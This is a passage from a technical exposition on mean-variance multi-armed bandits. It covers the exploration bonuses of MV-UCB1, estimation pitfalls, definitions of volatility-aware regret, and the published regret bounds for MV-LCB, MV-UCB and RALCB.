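The UCB1 proof needs a bonus that covers the estimation error. Hoeffding's inequality ensures this only for the sample mean, but MV-UCB1's score also includes the sample standard deviation, which needs its own bound.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, provide one. Take n ≥ 2 independent draws from a distribution on [0, 1] with standard deviation σ, and let s be the sample standard deviation computed with a divisor of n − 1. Then

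P( σ > s + √(2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1)) ) ≤ δ,

and the same bound holds for overestimates, with σ and s exchanged. The width does not depend on σ, which is surprising at first because noisier data usually mean wider intervals. The reason is that the error in the *variance* is proportional to σ. Maurer and Pontil show that, except with probability δ, σ² − s² is at most σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)). But σ² − s² equals (σ − s)(σ + s), which is at least (σ − s)σ whenever σ is the larger. Dividing by σ leaves the bound above.

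Apart from the n − 1, this margin is exactly twice Hoeffding's margin for the sample mean, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). What follows is a derivation from these two inequalities, not a published theorem. Set δ = t⁻⁴, as UCB1 does, so that Hoeffding's margin is √(2 log t / N). The score weights the error in the mean by ρ and the error in the standard deviation by 1 − ρ, so the bonus has to cover about

ρ√(2 log t / N) + (1 − ρ) · 2√(2 log t / N) = (2 − ρ)√(2 log t / N).

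This ignores the difference between N and N − 1, and it roughly doubles the probability of failure because either inequality can fail. The resulting bonus equals UCB1's at ρ = 1, is 50% wider at ρ = 0.5, and is twice as wide at ρ = 0. At ρ = 0, the unchanged bonus of MV-UCB1 is therefore only half the width that the proof requires.

At ρ = 0, a margin of √(2 log t / N) gives a failure probability of 1/t in Maurer and Pontil's inequality. The UCB1 proof uses 1/t⁴, which would require a margin twice as wide. That proof adds up the failure probabilities over as many as t possible counts in each round. With 1/t for each count, the sum for a single round can reach 1, and the total over all rounds grows linearly with the horizon, so the usual UCB1 proof doesn't apply at ρ = 0. For other values of ρ, the failure probability is t raised to the power −4/(2 − ρ)². Seldin's version of the proof needs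 only an exponent below −2, which the unchanged bonus achieves when ρ is above about 0.59.

None of this shows that MV-UCB1 performs badly at low ρ, because Maurer and Pontil's inequality gives a wider interval than necessary, according to *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2025). Their method estimates how much the squared deviations vary, instead of assuming something close to the worst case. In large samples, their interval for the standard deviation is at most half as wide as Maurer and Pontil's, and it was also narrower in their simulations with one uniform and two beta distributions. If the improvement held at every sample size, the correction factor would shrink from 2 − ρ to 1 and UCB1's bonus would be wide enough, because half of Maurer and Pontil's margin is Hoeffding's margin. But the result is for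 large samples, and the bonus matters most for arms with few pulls.

Sani and colleagues widen the exploration bonus of their variance-penalty policy, MV-LCB, by multiplying Hoeffding's margin by 5 + ρ̃. When the score is rescaled to put weight ρ on the mean and 1 − ρ on the variance, the multiplier becomes 5 − 4ρ, which falls from 5 when only variance counts to 1 when only the mean counts.

Multiplying c by 2 − ρ allows the standard argument to apply. If the horizon is short, it may be reasonable to keep the unchanged bonus and test it in simulation, since a larger bonus makes the policy pull worse arms more often.

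### How often the policy pulls a worse arm

As in the UCB1 proof, a worse arm can have the largest index only while twice its bonus is at least the score gap, unless a confidence bound fails. With the widened bonus, that requires

2(2 − ρ)√(2 log T / N) ≥ score gap,

and solving for N gives a ceiling of about

8(2 − ρ)² log T / (score gap)²

pulls, plus a few for failed bounds. This too is a derivation and not a published theorem. At ρ = 1 it reduces to the 8 ln T / Δ² that Auer and colleagues proved. If rewards have a range of c instead of 1, the ceiling gains a factor of c².

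For arms A and C the score gap is 0.30 × |2ρ − 1|. With T = 10,000, the ceilings are:

| ρ | Worse arm | Score gap | Ceiling on its pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.30 | 820 |
| 0.9 | A | 0.24 | 1,550 |
| 0.8 | A | 0.18 | 3,270 |
| 0.6 | A | 0.06 | 40,000 |
| 0 | C | 0.30 | 3,270 |

The ceiling rises by a factor of 49 when ρ falls from 1 to 0.6. The wider bonus contributes a factor of about 2, and the smaller gap a factor of 25. The wider bonus can never contribute more than a factor of 4, but the gap can shrink to zero as ρ approaches a switching point, so ρ affects exploration mainly by changing the gap between the scores. Lowering ρ can also reduce exploration. Going from 0.6 to 0, past the switching point at 0.5, cuts the ceiling by more than 90%.

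The last row also shows that ρ = 0 doesn't switch exploration off. Cuonzo and Deliu describe the policy as more conservative at lower ρ, but this refers to the arms it favours. The exploration bonus isn't multiplied by ρ, so an arm that has looked volatile still gets more pulls as log t grows.

At ρ = 0.6 the ceiling of 40,000 is four times the horizon, so it gives no guarantee at all. It is a poor forecast too. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) gives a deterministic formula for the pull counts of an ordinary UCB policy that closely matches its actual behaviour over finite horizons. A rough version for MV-UCB1 treats the sample scores as exact and assumes that the policy keeps the two indices equal. The worse arm's count n then solves

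√(2 log T / n) − √(2 log T / (T − n)) = score gap.

For A and C, this equation gives about 160 pulls of A at ρ = 1 and about 1,600 at ρ = 0.6, or about 2,200 at ρ = 0.6 with the widened bonus. So the policy will probably give C around 80% of the pulls even where the proof can't rule out A getting all of them. The ceiling is useful for comparing settings, but the equation is better for planning a budget.

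### When the standard deviation is zero

After two initial pulls, an arm's sample standard deviation can be positive, but it can also be zero. Arm C's rewards are always 0 or 1, and its first two are the same 68% of the time. There is an 11% chance that its first ten rewards are all 1.

In MV-UCB1, a false zero removes the arm's variance penalty, so the policy pulls the arm more often, and those pulls usually reveal the variation soon, as happened in the trace. In UCB-V, a false zero instead removes the main part of the arm's bonus. Without the extra term 3bζ log t / N in the index, the policy might never return to a good arm whose early rewards happened to be low. This term does not depend on the sample variance, and it grows with log t until the policy pulls the arm again.

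MV-UCB1 therefore corrects the fault by itself if many pulls are available, but the fault can still do harm in a trial with forty patients. It is easy to spot in a log of the policy's estimates, where it appears as a standard deviation of exactly zero on an arm with few pulls. One remedy is a longer initial phase. Another is to start each arm with a guess, as Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas do when they construct their intervals. They use an imaginary first reward of 1/2 and an imaginary squared deviation of 1/4, then measure each real reward against the running mean before it. For two rewards of 1, the estimated standard deviation is 0.43 instead of 0, which happens to be close to C's true 0.40.

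The guess overstates the risk of constant arms. An arm that always returns 0.5 would still have an estimated standard deviation of 0.10 after 24 pulls. If the designer knows that an arm is constant, as with cash, it is better to enter its true mean and a standard deviation of zero by hand.

### A rare loss that has not happened yet

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 0.70 in 98% of rounds and 0 in the other 2%, and a second arm always gives 0.65. At ρ = 0.5 their true scores are 0.294 and 0.325, so the second arm is better. But until the first arm gives a zero, it has a sample mean of 0.70, a sample standard deviation of zero and a score of 0.35. It has a 13% chance of giving no zeros in its first 100 pulls.

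The exploration bonus does not protect against losses the policy hasn't yet observed. It accounts for estimation error only in the optimistic direction, so the policy treats unobserved outcomes as potentially good. A larger bonus makes the policy try more arms, and it discovers these losses by incurring them.

The symptom is a score that barely moves for a long time and then drops in a single round. If the loss comes on the risky arm's 50th pull, the arm's score falls from 0.35 to 0.294. With more data, the standard deviation can react too little to a large loss. If a fund's daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.0083 over a year of 250 trading days, adding one day with a return of −0.0852, the worst in Cuonzo and Deliu's market data, raises it only to about 0.0099.

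If past data or expert judgement suggest that such losses are possible, the designer can include some in the arm's starting history, for example one loss among fifty imaginary rewards. The imaginary rewards should count towards the mean and standard deviation but not towards N_i in the bonus, otherwise the policy will explore the arm as if it had already tried it fifty times. Losses that would be unacceptable even once need a hard limit outside the policy, such as a rule that stops a treatment after a serious side effect.

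Conversely, if the best arm has its rare loss early, the policy may rarely pull it for a long time. With rewards of 0.70 and 0 in its first two pulls, the arm above has a mean of 0.35, a standard deviation of 0.35 and a score of 0 at ρ = 0.5. Audibert and colleagues found that the regret of policies that maximise the mean usually stays near its logarithmic average. In some runs, though, the best arm starts so badly that the policy hardly ever returns to it, and regret grows in proportion to the horizon. The probability of such a run falls only polynomially with the horizon. They advise exploring more if this risk matters. In MV-UCB1 that means a larger β, which raises average regret.

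### A badly scaled c

If c is much too large, the bonuses outweigh the scores and the policy pulls all arms about equally often. If it is much too small, the policy commits to whichever arm looks best after the initial pulls.

The first mistake is easy to make with daily market returns. After 1,800 rounds, with 600 on each of three arms, the bonus with c = 1 is about 0.158, nineteen times the standard deviation of the equal split's returns in Cuonzo and Deliu's data. They set c to 0.1, which reduces the bonus to 0.016. The equal split's returns run from −0.0852 to 0.0631, a range of 0.148, so their c is about a third too small by the b − a rule. With this c, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the failure probability by about t^(−1.8) instead of t⁻⁴, and the UCB1 proof no longer applies even at ρ = 1.

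That may still have been a sensible choice. Izri and colleagues tested several UCB policies on film recommendations with rewards between 0 and 5. With the correct range of 5 in the bonus, every policy had nearly linear regret over the 3,000 rounds. UCB1 did much better with a range of 1, which is smaller than the theory requires. A bonus large enough for the worst distribution on the range can take longer to shrink than the experiment lasts.

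Audibert and colleagues proved that if the constants in UCB-V's bonus are too small, its regret grows polynomially instead of logarithmically. In MV-UCB1, a c that is too small shows up when runs with the same settings settle on different arms, depending on the first few rewards. Detecting this takes many runs, so the designer has to simulate them beforehand, with past data or invented arms. If c is too large, the pull counts are still nearly equal late in the run. This is visible in a single run, although it can also mean that the arms have nearly equal scores.

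If each of the K arms has been played T/K times, its exploration bonus is c√(2K log T / T), which is 0.061 for two arms, 10,000 rounds and c = 1. If the gap between the arms' scores is much smaller than this bonus, the policy can't reliably concentrate on the better arm, and the designer needs more rounds, a smaller c or fewer arms.

Rescaling the rewards to [0, 1] does not avoid the choice of c. With a standard-deviation penalty, replacing every reward x by (x − a)/(b − a) and setting c = 1 gives the same pulls as keeping the original rewards and setting c = b − a. Either way, the designer has to guess the reward bounds a and b before the first round. If a reward later falls outside the assumed range, the simplest fix is to increase c to the width of the new range and recompute the indices, since the stored means and standard deviations remain correct.

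## Deciding how to measure volatility and regret

The score and the exploration bonus determine which arms the policy pulls. To judge how well it pulled them, the designer needs a regret that takes volatility into account, and "volatility" can mean at least three things:

- the spread of an arm's reward distribution, which is the σ_i in the score
- the spread of the rewards within one run
- the spread of the total reward across many possible runs

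The choice of volatility measure hardly matters for a policy that always pulls the same arm. If that arm is i, the rewards in a run have a variance of about σ_i² and their total has a variance of Tσ_i², so the arm with the lowest variance is the steadiest by every measure. The measures are no longer equivalent when a policy uses more than one arm, as a policy that has to learn always does.

### Whose risk is it?

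Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, use the spread within a run to measure risk for the holder of a financial security, who dislikes fluctuations along the way. Someone saving for retirement may care only about the final amount, so the spread of the total is the better measure. Like Sani and colleagues, they use the spread within a run for clinical trials, because it captures how much outcomes differ between patients. A doctor who wants to know how risky a treatment is for the next patient needs the spread of that treatment's arm alone.

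A policy can have no volatility by one measure and a lot by another. Sani and colleagues use the two constant arms from earlier, which always give rewards of 0 and 1, to compare a policy that picks one arm at random and stays with it to a policy that alternates between them. The table adds a policy that chooses an arm by a fair coin toss in every round. All three have an expected total reward of 500 over 1,000 rounds.

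| Policy | Standard deviation of each arm | Standard deviation within a run | Standard deviation of the total across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin every round | 0 | about 0.5 | about 16 |
| Toss a coin once and stay | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The retirement saver should alternate, and the investor who dislikes fluctuations should toss once and stay.

The conflict is just as strong with arms A and C from the earlier examples, which have means of 0.50 and 0.80 and standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.40. Suppose a policy settles on A in half of its runs and on C in the other half. Over 10,000 rounds, its total is near 5,000 or near 8,000, so the standard deviation across runs is about 1,500. If the policy instead pulls each arm 5,000 times in every run, the standard deviation of the total is only about 29. The saver's main risk is that the policy settles on different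 arms in different runs, and the volatility of the arms themselves adds very little to it.

### Mean-variance regret

Sani and colleagues define regret using the variance of rewards within a run. Let Z_t be the reward in round t, Z̄ the average reward over T rounds, and V = (1/T) Σ (Z_t − Z̄)² the variance. The run is scored like an arm, as ρ̃Z̄ − V. The per-round mean-variance regret is the score that T pulls of the best arm would have produced, minus the run's score. The policy doesn't observe most of those T rewards from the best arm, but a simulation can draw them. Vakili and Zhao multiply this regret by T to make it cumulative, then take its expectation.

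The variance V mixes rewards from different arms. To separate them:

1. Group the rewards by arm. The average reward is then Z̄ = Σ (N_i/T) μ̂_i, the sample means weighted by each arm's share of the pulls.
2. For a reward X from arm i, split the distance to Z̄ into two parts: X − Z̄ = (X − μ̂_i) + (μ̂_i − Z̄).
3. Square this and add it up over all the rewards of arm i. The cross term is 2(μ̂_i − Z̄) Σ (X − μ̂_i), which is zero because deviations from a sample mean always add up to zero.
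4. Add up the arms and divide by T:

V = Σ (N_i/T) σ̂_i² + Σ (N_i/T)(μ̂_i − Z̄)².

The first sum is the average variance of the arms pulled. The second is the exploration risk, the extra variance that comes from using arms with different means. Substituting V into the score of the run gives

ρ̃Z̄ − V = Σ (N_i/T)(ρ̃μ̂_i − σ̂_i²) − Σ (N_i/T)(μ̂_i − Z̄)².

So, apart from sampling error, the per-round regret is the average score gap of the arms pulled plus the exploration risk.

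If a policy pulls A and C equally often, their variances of 0.01 and 0.16 average 0.085. The overall mean is 0.65, and each arm's mean is 0.15 away from it, so the exploration risk is 0.15² = 0.0225. The variance of the rewards is therefore 0.085 + 0.0225 = 0.1075. At ρ̃ = 1, A scores 0.49 and C scores 0.64, so C is best and the average gap from its score is 0.075. The regret is 0.075 + 0.0225 = 0.0975 per round, or 975 over 10,000 rounds.

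The order of the pulls does not affect exploration risk, so "switching" is a slightly misleading word for its cause. A policy that pulls A for 5,000 rounds and then C for 5,000 switches once, but has the same exploration risk as one that alternates throughout. For two arms, the exploration risk is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in means, where p is the share of pulls that go to one arm. It is zero if the means are equal, and otherwise largest when the pulls are evenly split.

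### The cost of a single pull

Vakili and Zhao point out that a pull's contribution to mean-variance regret depends on the rest of the run. With ordinary regret, each pull of a given worse arm adds a fixed amount. If the policy pulls C nearly always, one pull of A adds 0.24 to the mean-variance regret, which is its score gap of 0.15 plus the squared difference in means, 0.09. If the policy already splits its pulls evenly, one more pull of A adds only 0.15, because it no longer increases the exploration risk.

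They give an exact formula for the expected cumulative regret. Write g_i for the score gap of arm i, d_i for the difference between its mean and the best arm's, and μ_* and σ_* for the mean and standard deviation of the best arm. (Here "best" means best by score, so μ_* need not be the highest mean.) Then the regret against always pulling the best arm is

Σ E[N_i](g_i + d_i²) − (1/T) E[(Σ N_i(μ̂_i − μ_*))²] + σ_*².

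The first sum adds the full penalty for every pull of a worse arm, which is 0.24 in the example. The second term subtracts part of that penalty, because the average reward of the run moves towards the arms that the policy pulls. This term contains squares and products of the pull counts, so expected counts alone aren't enough to compute the regret exactly. They are enough for an upper bound, because the subtracted term is never negative.

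Exploration risk can be the larger part of regret. In one simulation, Sani and colleagues use two Gaussian arms with means of 1.0 and 0.5 and variances of 0.05 and 0.25, and set ρ̃ to 0. A rare pull of the worse arm adds 0.20 to the regret because its variance is higher and 0.25 because its mean is different.

### Pseudo-regret

Most of the analysis by Sani and colleagues uses a simpler quantity, the pseudo-regret, which replaces the sample means and variances with the true ones. Per round it is

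Σ (N_i/T) g_i + (2/T²) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} N_i N_j (μ_i − μ_j)².

The second term is four times the exploration risk. The double sum counts every pair of arms twice, and the 2 in front doubles it again to allow for errors in the sample means. When A and C are pulled equally often, the term is 0.09, while the exploration risk is 0.0225. The excess is harmless in an upper bound, but a plot of the pseudo-regret from a simulation will overstate the exploration risk.

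In the ordinary bandit problem, pseudo-regret and regret have the same expectation. Sani and colleagues note that this is not true in the mean-variance problem, so they relate the two with a bound that holds with high probability. The bound is loose. For two arms, ρ̃ = 1, 10,000 rounds and 95% confidence, it allows the regret to exceed the pseudo-regret by about 0.48 per round, which is five times the regret of splitting the pulls evenly between arms A and C.

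Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018) use a cleaner version, proxy regret, in *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*. They mix the arms' true reward distributions in proportion to how often each arm was pulled, then apply the risk criterion to the mixture. With a variance penalty, this gives the average score gap plus the exploration risk, counted once.

### The best policy may use several arms

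So far the benchmark has been a policy that always pulls the arm with the best score. In the ordinary bandit problem, no policy can beat the corresponding benchmark in expectation, even if it knows all the distributions. Vakili and Zhao found that this is not true when performance also depends on the variance of rewards within a run.

Their example has two rounds, ρ̃ = 1 and two Gaussian arms. Arm 1 has mean 0 and variance 1, and arm 2 has mean 1 and variance 2.1, so arm 1 has the better score, −1 against −1.1. The loss of a run is the sum of the squared deviations from its average reward, minus the sum of the rewards. Always pulling arm 1 has an expected loss of 1. Another policy pulls arm 1 first. If the reward is below 0.5, it pulls arm 1 again, and otherwise it pulls arm 2. Vakili and Zhao report that this policy's expected loss is below 0.7, and direct calculation gives about 0.66. Switching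 to arm 2 after a high first reward helps because arm 2's rewards tend to be higher and closer to the first.

However, the example doubles the variance penalty for pulling the same arm twice. Two rewards from the same arm have an expected sum of squared deviations of σ², not 2σ², because the average is calculated from the same two rewards. With the correct penalty, always pulling arm 2 has an expected cost of 2.1 − 2 = 0.1, which is lower than that of either policy in the comparison. The example therefore proves that the arm with the best score can be the wrong one to stay with, but not that the best policy has to switch. A policy that starts with arm 2 and moves to arm 1 whenever the first reward is below 0.05 easily repairs the example, because its expected cost is about −0.12, lower than that of always pulling either arm.

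How much does this matter over a long run? Vakili and Zhao prove that even the best policy with full knowledge improves on always pulling the best-scoring arm by at most

σ_max² (1 + Σ d_i²/g_i)

in total, where σ_max is the largest standard deviation of any arm and the sum runs over the other arms. For A and C at ρ̃ = 1, this is 0.16 × (1 + 0.09/0.15) ≈ 0.26, however many rounds there are. That is about the cost of one mistaken pull of A. If the score gaps are tiny the expression becomes very large, but a second bound, which grows only with log T, then takes over. A designer can safely use the best single arm as the benchmark unless the run is very short.

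Cassel and colleagues obtain a similar long-run result for many other criteria. Staying with one arm is asymptotically optimal if the criterion is continuous and no mixture of reward distributions scores higher than the best distribution in the mixture. Their examples include mean minus variance and a version of the Sharpe ratio with a small constant added to the variance.

### Arm-based regret

Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee (2014), in *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, define regret in a way that leaves out exploration risk. Each round adds the score gap of the arm pulled, so the total regret is Σ N_i g_i. This is ordinary regret with scores in place of means. Tan and colleagues use the same form as their general definition of regret for risk-aware bandits.

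Zimin and colleagues considered evaluating the whole sequence of rewards, as Sani and colleagues do, but objected that this could penalize a policy for switching between two equally good arms. Whether that penalty is a fault depends on the user. If each patient receives one treatment and two treatments have the same score, a doctor may have no reason to mind which patient gets which. But an investor who switches between two funds with different average returns experiences the extra variation.

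Arm-based regret also works with any function of the mean and variance. The functions Zimin and colleagues discuss include one that puts a ceiling on variance and another, written for losses, that adds λ times the standard deviation to the mean. If a loss is 1 minus a reward and λ = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the second function ranks the arms exactly as MV-UCB1 does, and multiplying its regret by ρ gives the regret in MV-UCB1's units.

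### Judging the sequence by its standard deviation

The decomposition above depends on variances adding up. Because standard deviations don't add up, judging the whole sequence with MV-UCB1's score, ρZ̄ − (1 − ρ)√V, introduces an additional penalty for mixing.

At ρ = 0.5, A and C both have a score of 0.200, so the arm-based regret is zero however the policy divides its pulls. With an even split, the average of the two standard deviations is 0.25, but the sequence's standard deviation is √0.1075 ≈ 0.328. Its score is therefore 0.161, a loss of 0.039 per round. The different means cause only part of this loss. If both arms had the same mean, the sequence's standard deviation would still be √0.085 ≈ 0.292, because the square root of the average variance is higher than the average standard deviation when the arms' volatilities differ. Mixing such arms therefore lowers the score even when there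 is no exploration risk in the usual sense.

Cassel and colleagues do not include mean minus standard deviation among their examples, but the same inequality applies to it. A mixture's mean is the average of the arms' means, and its standard deviation is at least the average of theirs, so no mixture can score above the best arm. For rewards in [0, 1], Cassel and colleagues' condition holds, and staying with one arm is asymptotically optimal for this measure too.

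The extra loss is greatest when the best arm is very steady, because a few volatile rewards stand out in an otherwise calm sequence. At ρ = 0.4, A has the best score, 0.14, and C has a score of 0.08, so arm-based regret adds 0.06 for each pull of C. If C gets 1% of the pulls, the loss in the sequence's score is about 0.56 per pull of C, more than nine times as much.

Cash is the extreme case. Suppose a policy holds cash on 1,980 of 2,000 days and, on the other 20, the equal split of funds from Cuonzo and Deliu's market data, which has a daily standard deviation of 0.0083. The standard deviation of the policy's daily returns is about 0.00083, a tenth of the split's, although the policy holds the split on only 1% of days. When the share of volatile pulls is near zero, the standard deviation grows with the square root of that share, so the first few exploratory pulls add the most volatility.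 A guarantee that the policy rarely pulls the wrong arm therefore gives a much weaker guarantee about the volatility of the whole sequence.

### A yardstick for MV-UCB1

Arm-based regret is the most suitable measure of how well MV-UCB1 learns. The policy's index estimates each arm's score separately and has no term for the variance added by mixing arms, so it makes sense to measure how often the policy pulled arms with worse scores and how much worse they were. A bound on how often each worse arm is pulled also converts directly into a bound on this regret.

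An investor also has reason to look at the sequence of returns. Cuonzo and Deliu define regret only in the ordinary sense, using mean rewards. On market data they judge MV-UCB1 by its total return, its Sharpe ratio, its maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a previous peak) and its Calmar ratio, which divides annual return by that fall. The Sharpe ratio includes the variability added by mixing arms because it uses the standard deviation of the returns actually received. The drawdown also depends on the order of those returns, which doesn't affect their variance. None of these measures shows whether the policy found the arm with the best score, and a single market history can't show how much the total return would vary across runs.

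Simulations can measure all of this if the designer keeps the runs separate. The designer should calculate the variance within each run and average it over the runs, then calculate the variance across runs from each run's total reward. Pooling the rewards of all runs into one sample mixes the two variances. With the arms that always return 0 and 1, the pooled standard deviation is about 0.5 both for the policy that alternates between them and for the one that tosses a coin once to choose an arm and stays with it.

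## Regret guarantees when one arm is clearly best

A regret guarantee is an upper bound on how much a policy can lose over T rounds. Sani et al. and Hu et al. state theirs per round, while Zimin et al. and Vakili and Zhao state theirs for the whole run. Multiplying the per-round bounds by T puts them all on the cumulative scale, so (log T)/T becomes log T and 1/√T becomes √T. The guarantees below apply to arms that stay fixed as T grows, with one arm strictly better than the rest. As before, g_i is the score gap of arm i, and d_i is the difference between its mean and the best arm's mean.

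A rate such as log T omits the constant in front of it, which can be very large. Arms A and C illustrate its size. With a variance penalty at ρ̃ = 1, C's score is better than A's by 0.15, and their means differ by 0.30.

### MV-LCB and its three-step proof

With the sign arranged so that larger is better, the index of MV-LCB is

ρ̃μ̂_i − σ̂_i² + (5 + ρ̃)√(log(1/δ) / (2N_i)).

The designer fixes the failure probability δ before the first round. Sani and colleagues recommend δ = 1/T², so the designer must know the horizon T in advance.

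The proof first bounds the estimation error in terms of Hoeffding's margin, ε = √(log(1/δ)/(2N_i)). With probability at least 1 − 6KTδ, every sample mean is within ε of the true mean and every sample variance is within 5ε of the true variance, for all arms and all counts up to T. The score weights the mean by ρ̃ and the variance by 1, so its error is at most (5 + ρ̃)ε, which is the source of the factor 5 + ρ̃.

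The 5 is larger than it needs to be for rewards in [0, 1]. Measure each reward from 1/2, which leaves the variance unchanged. The squared distances then lie between 0 and 1/4, so Hoeffding's margin for their average is ε/4. Subtracting the square of the sample mean adds an error of at most ε. The total is 1.25ε, a quarter of the published margin. (This is a direct calculation, not a result from the paper.)

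The second step counts pulls. As in the UCB1 proof, the policy pulls a worse arm i only while twice its bonus, 2(5 + ρ̃)ε, is at least its score gap, unless a confidence bound has failed. Solving for the count with δ = 1/T² gives

N_i ≤ 4(5 + ρ̃)² log T / g_i² + 1.

For arm A over 10,000 rounds, this upper bound is about 59,000 pulls, which is useless because it exceeds the number of rounds. Changing only the loose constant, from 5 to 1.25, lowers the bound to about 8,300 pulls, which is a weak guarantee.

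The last step puts these counts into the decomposition of regret into score gaps and exploration risk. The result is Theorem 1 of Sani and colleagues, which bounds the expected pseudo-regret by

8(5 + ρ̃)² log T · Σ (1/g_i + 4d_i²/g_i²) + 128(5 + ρ̃)⁴ (log² T / T) · S + (17 + 6ρ̃)K.

The first sum runs over the worse arms, and S is the sum of (μ_i − μ_j)²/(g_i² g_j²) over ordered pairs of different worse arms. The terms with squared differences in means come from exploration risk, and they can dominate. For arm A, for example, 4d_i²/g_i² is 16, while 1/g_i is 6.7.

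### From √T to log T

The theorem gives a cumulative pseudo-regret of order log T. This is better than the order log² T that Sani and colleagues state in their summary of the bound, and which Vakili and Zhao repeat. On the cumulative scale, the log² T term is divided by T, so it vanishes as T grows, and with only two arms there is no such term.

The bound loses its logarithmic order in the step from pseudo-regret to regret. The lemma that connects them adds a term of order √(T log T), so the published regret bound is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. This term comes from sampling error. An arm's average after N_i pulls is off by roughly 1/√N_i, so its total is off by roughly √N_i. The proof adds up these errors using only the fact that the worse arms together receive at most T pulls, but the same paper shows that they receive on the order of log T pulls. Using that count instead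 would reduce the extra term to order log T.

Vakili and Zhao closed the gap differently in 2016. Their exact formula for expected regret gives an upper bound that depends only on expected pull counts, so no conversion from pseudo-regret is necessary. Their policy, MV-UCB, uses the bonus b√(log t / N_i), with the current round t in place of the horizon. They prove that its regret is at most

Σ (4b² log T / g_i² + 5)(g_i + d_i²) + a constant,

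provided that b is at least √3(2 + ρ̃)/√a and no gap exceeds 2(2 + ρ̃). The number a describes how tightly the rewards concentrate around their mean. For rewards in [0, 1], a = 2 is valid and the condition on the gaps always holds, so 4b² can be as small as 6(2 + ρ̃)². The constant includes an allowance for the small advantage that the best policy with full knowledge can have over always pulling the best arm.

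The upper bound on pulls of arm A over 10,000 rounds is now about 22,100, and each pull adds 0.24 to the regret. The regret bound falls below the regret from always pulling A only after about 41,000 rounds.

The theorem requires the squared deviation (X − μ)² to be sub-Gaussian once its mean is subtracted, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian distribution. Rewards don't have to be bounded, though bounded rewards always meet this condition. Gaussian rewards fail it because squaring a Gaussian variable makes its tails heavier. Vakili and Zhao note that a modified index handles these heavier tails with the same order of regret, but they don't work out the details, and their simulations use Gaussian arms.

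### No policy can beat log T

Vakili and Zhao also prove a lower bound. It applies to every policy that is consistent, meaning that for some α below 1, its expected number of pulls of each worse arm stays below T^α whatever the reward distributions are. This excludes policies that always pull arm 1 and do well only when arm 1 happens to be best. For a policy that is consistent for every α, however small, regret eventually grows at least as fast as

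log T · Σ (g_i + d_i²) / I(f_i, f_*).

Here I(f_i, f_*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly rewards from arm i reveal that they don't follow the best arm's distribution.

The argument is based on changing a worse arm just enough to make it the best. A policy that almost never pulls this arm in the original problem receives nearly the same rewards in both problems, so it would almost never pull the arm in the changed problem either. A consistent policy can't do that, so it has to pull the arm on the order of log T times, which is enough to distinguish the two problems.

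The upper and lower bounds both contain the factor g_i + d_i², so the squared difference in means, d_i², is an unavoidable part of the regret, at least when regret includes exploration risk. If all arms have the same mean, that term is zero and the problem behaves like an ordinary bandit with score gaps in place of gaps in means.

The constants in the lower and upper bounds are still far apart. For two coins that pay 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, again with ρ̃ = 1, the lower bound is about 2.2 log T and the upper bound for MV-UCB is about 170 log T, roughly 80 times as large.

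The lower bound also assumes that a single number determines each arm's distribution. This holds for coins, where the probability p of paying 1 fixes both the mean, p, and the variance, p(1 − p), but not for Gaussian arms with unknown mean and unknown variance. The bound further requires that arms with nearly equal scores be nearly equally hard to distinguish from any third arm. Coins can violate this condition at ρ̃ = 0, because coins with p = 1/4 and p = 3/4 have the same variance. Vakili and Zhao think it is reasonable to expect the logarithmic order for general distributions, since their upper bound needs no such restriction, but they have not proved it.

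### RALCB

Hu and colleagues designed their policy, the Risk-Aware Lower Confidence Bound algorithm or RALCB, for a wider range of rewards. Its index is

ρμ̂_i − (1 − ρ)σ̂_i² + h(8 log t / N_i),

where

h(x) = ρθ√x + (1 − ρ)θ²x + 32(1 − ρ)θ² max(√(x/2), x).

The first term of h covers the error in the sample mean. The last term covers the error in the average squared deviation from the true mean, and the middle term corrects for measuring deviations from the sample mean instead. h includes a maximum because squared rewards can have heavy tails. For an arm with fewer than 16 log t pulls, about 147 at t = 10,000, the margin has to grow faster than a square root. A concentration bound from Tan and colleagues for the same kind of rewards also changes form between small and large errors.

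The assumptions are as follows:

- Every arm's rewards are sub-Gaussian with a common parameter θ. In plain words, the designer knows a Gaussian spread that is wide enough to cover the tails of every arm. For rewards in [0, 1], θ = 1/2 always works. For market returns, the designer has to estimate it from past data.
- Rewards from different rounds are independent, but rewards from different arms in the same round may be correlated, as when two funds fall together. The proof allows this because it adds up failure probabilities, which is valid whether or not the failures are related.
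- The policy does not need the horizon in advance. Hu and colleagues object that MV-LCB changes with T, so its bound describes a different policy at each horizon and not one policy that keeps running.

Allowing correlation lets the designer define arms as fixed baskets of assets. For instance, three assets give three equally weighted pairs. If two assets are sub-Gaussian with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, an equal mix is sub-Gaussian with parameter (θ₁ + θ₂)/2, even if they are correlated. Using baskets restores some of the diversification that single-arm policies lose, but only among baskets chosen beforehand.

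On the cumulative scale, the theorem bounds expected regret by

Σ (8 log T / h⁻¹(g_i/2) + 5)(g_i + 2D_i²) + 5 Σ σ_i²,

where h⁻¹ is the inverse of h, D_i is the largest difference between arm i's mean and any other arm's, and the first sum runs over the worse arms. The gap has to be in this score's units, so arm A's is 0.075 at ρ = 0.5. (The theorem as printed leaves out the factor 1 − ρ on the variances, but the proof includes it.)

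The rate is again log T, but the constant is very large. With θ = 1/2, the upper bound on pulls of arm A over 10,000 rounds is about 497,000, more than twenty times the bound for MV-UCB. Doubling θ multiplies this bound by about 15, so a cautious guess about the noise makes it much looser. Hu and colleagues also give a regret bound that holds with probability at least 1 − K/T³. It has an extra term of order √(T log T) on the cumulative scale, so only the bound on expected regret is logarithmic.

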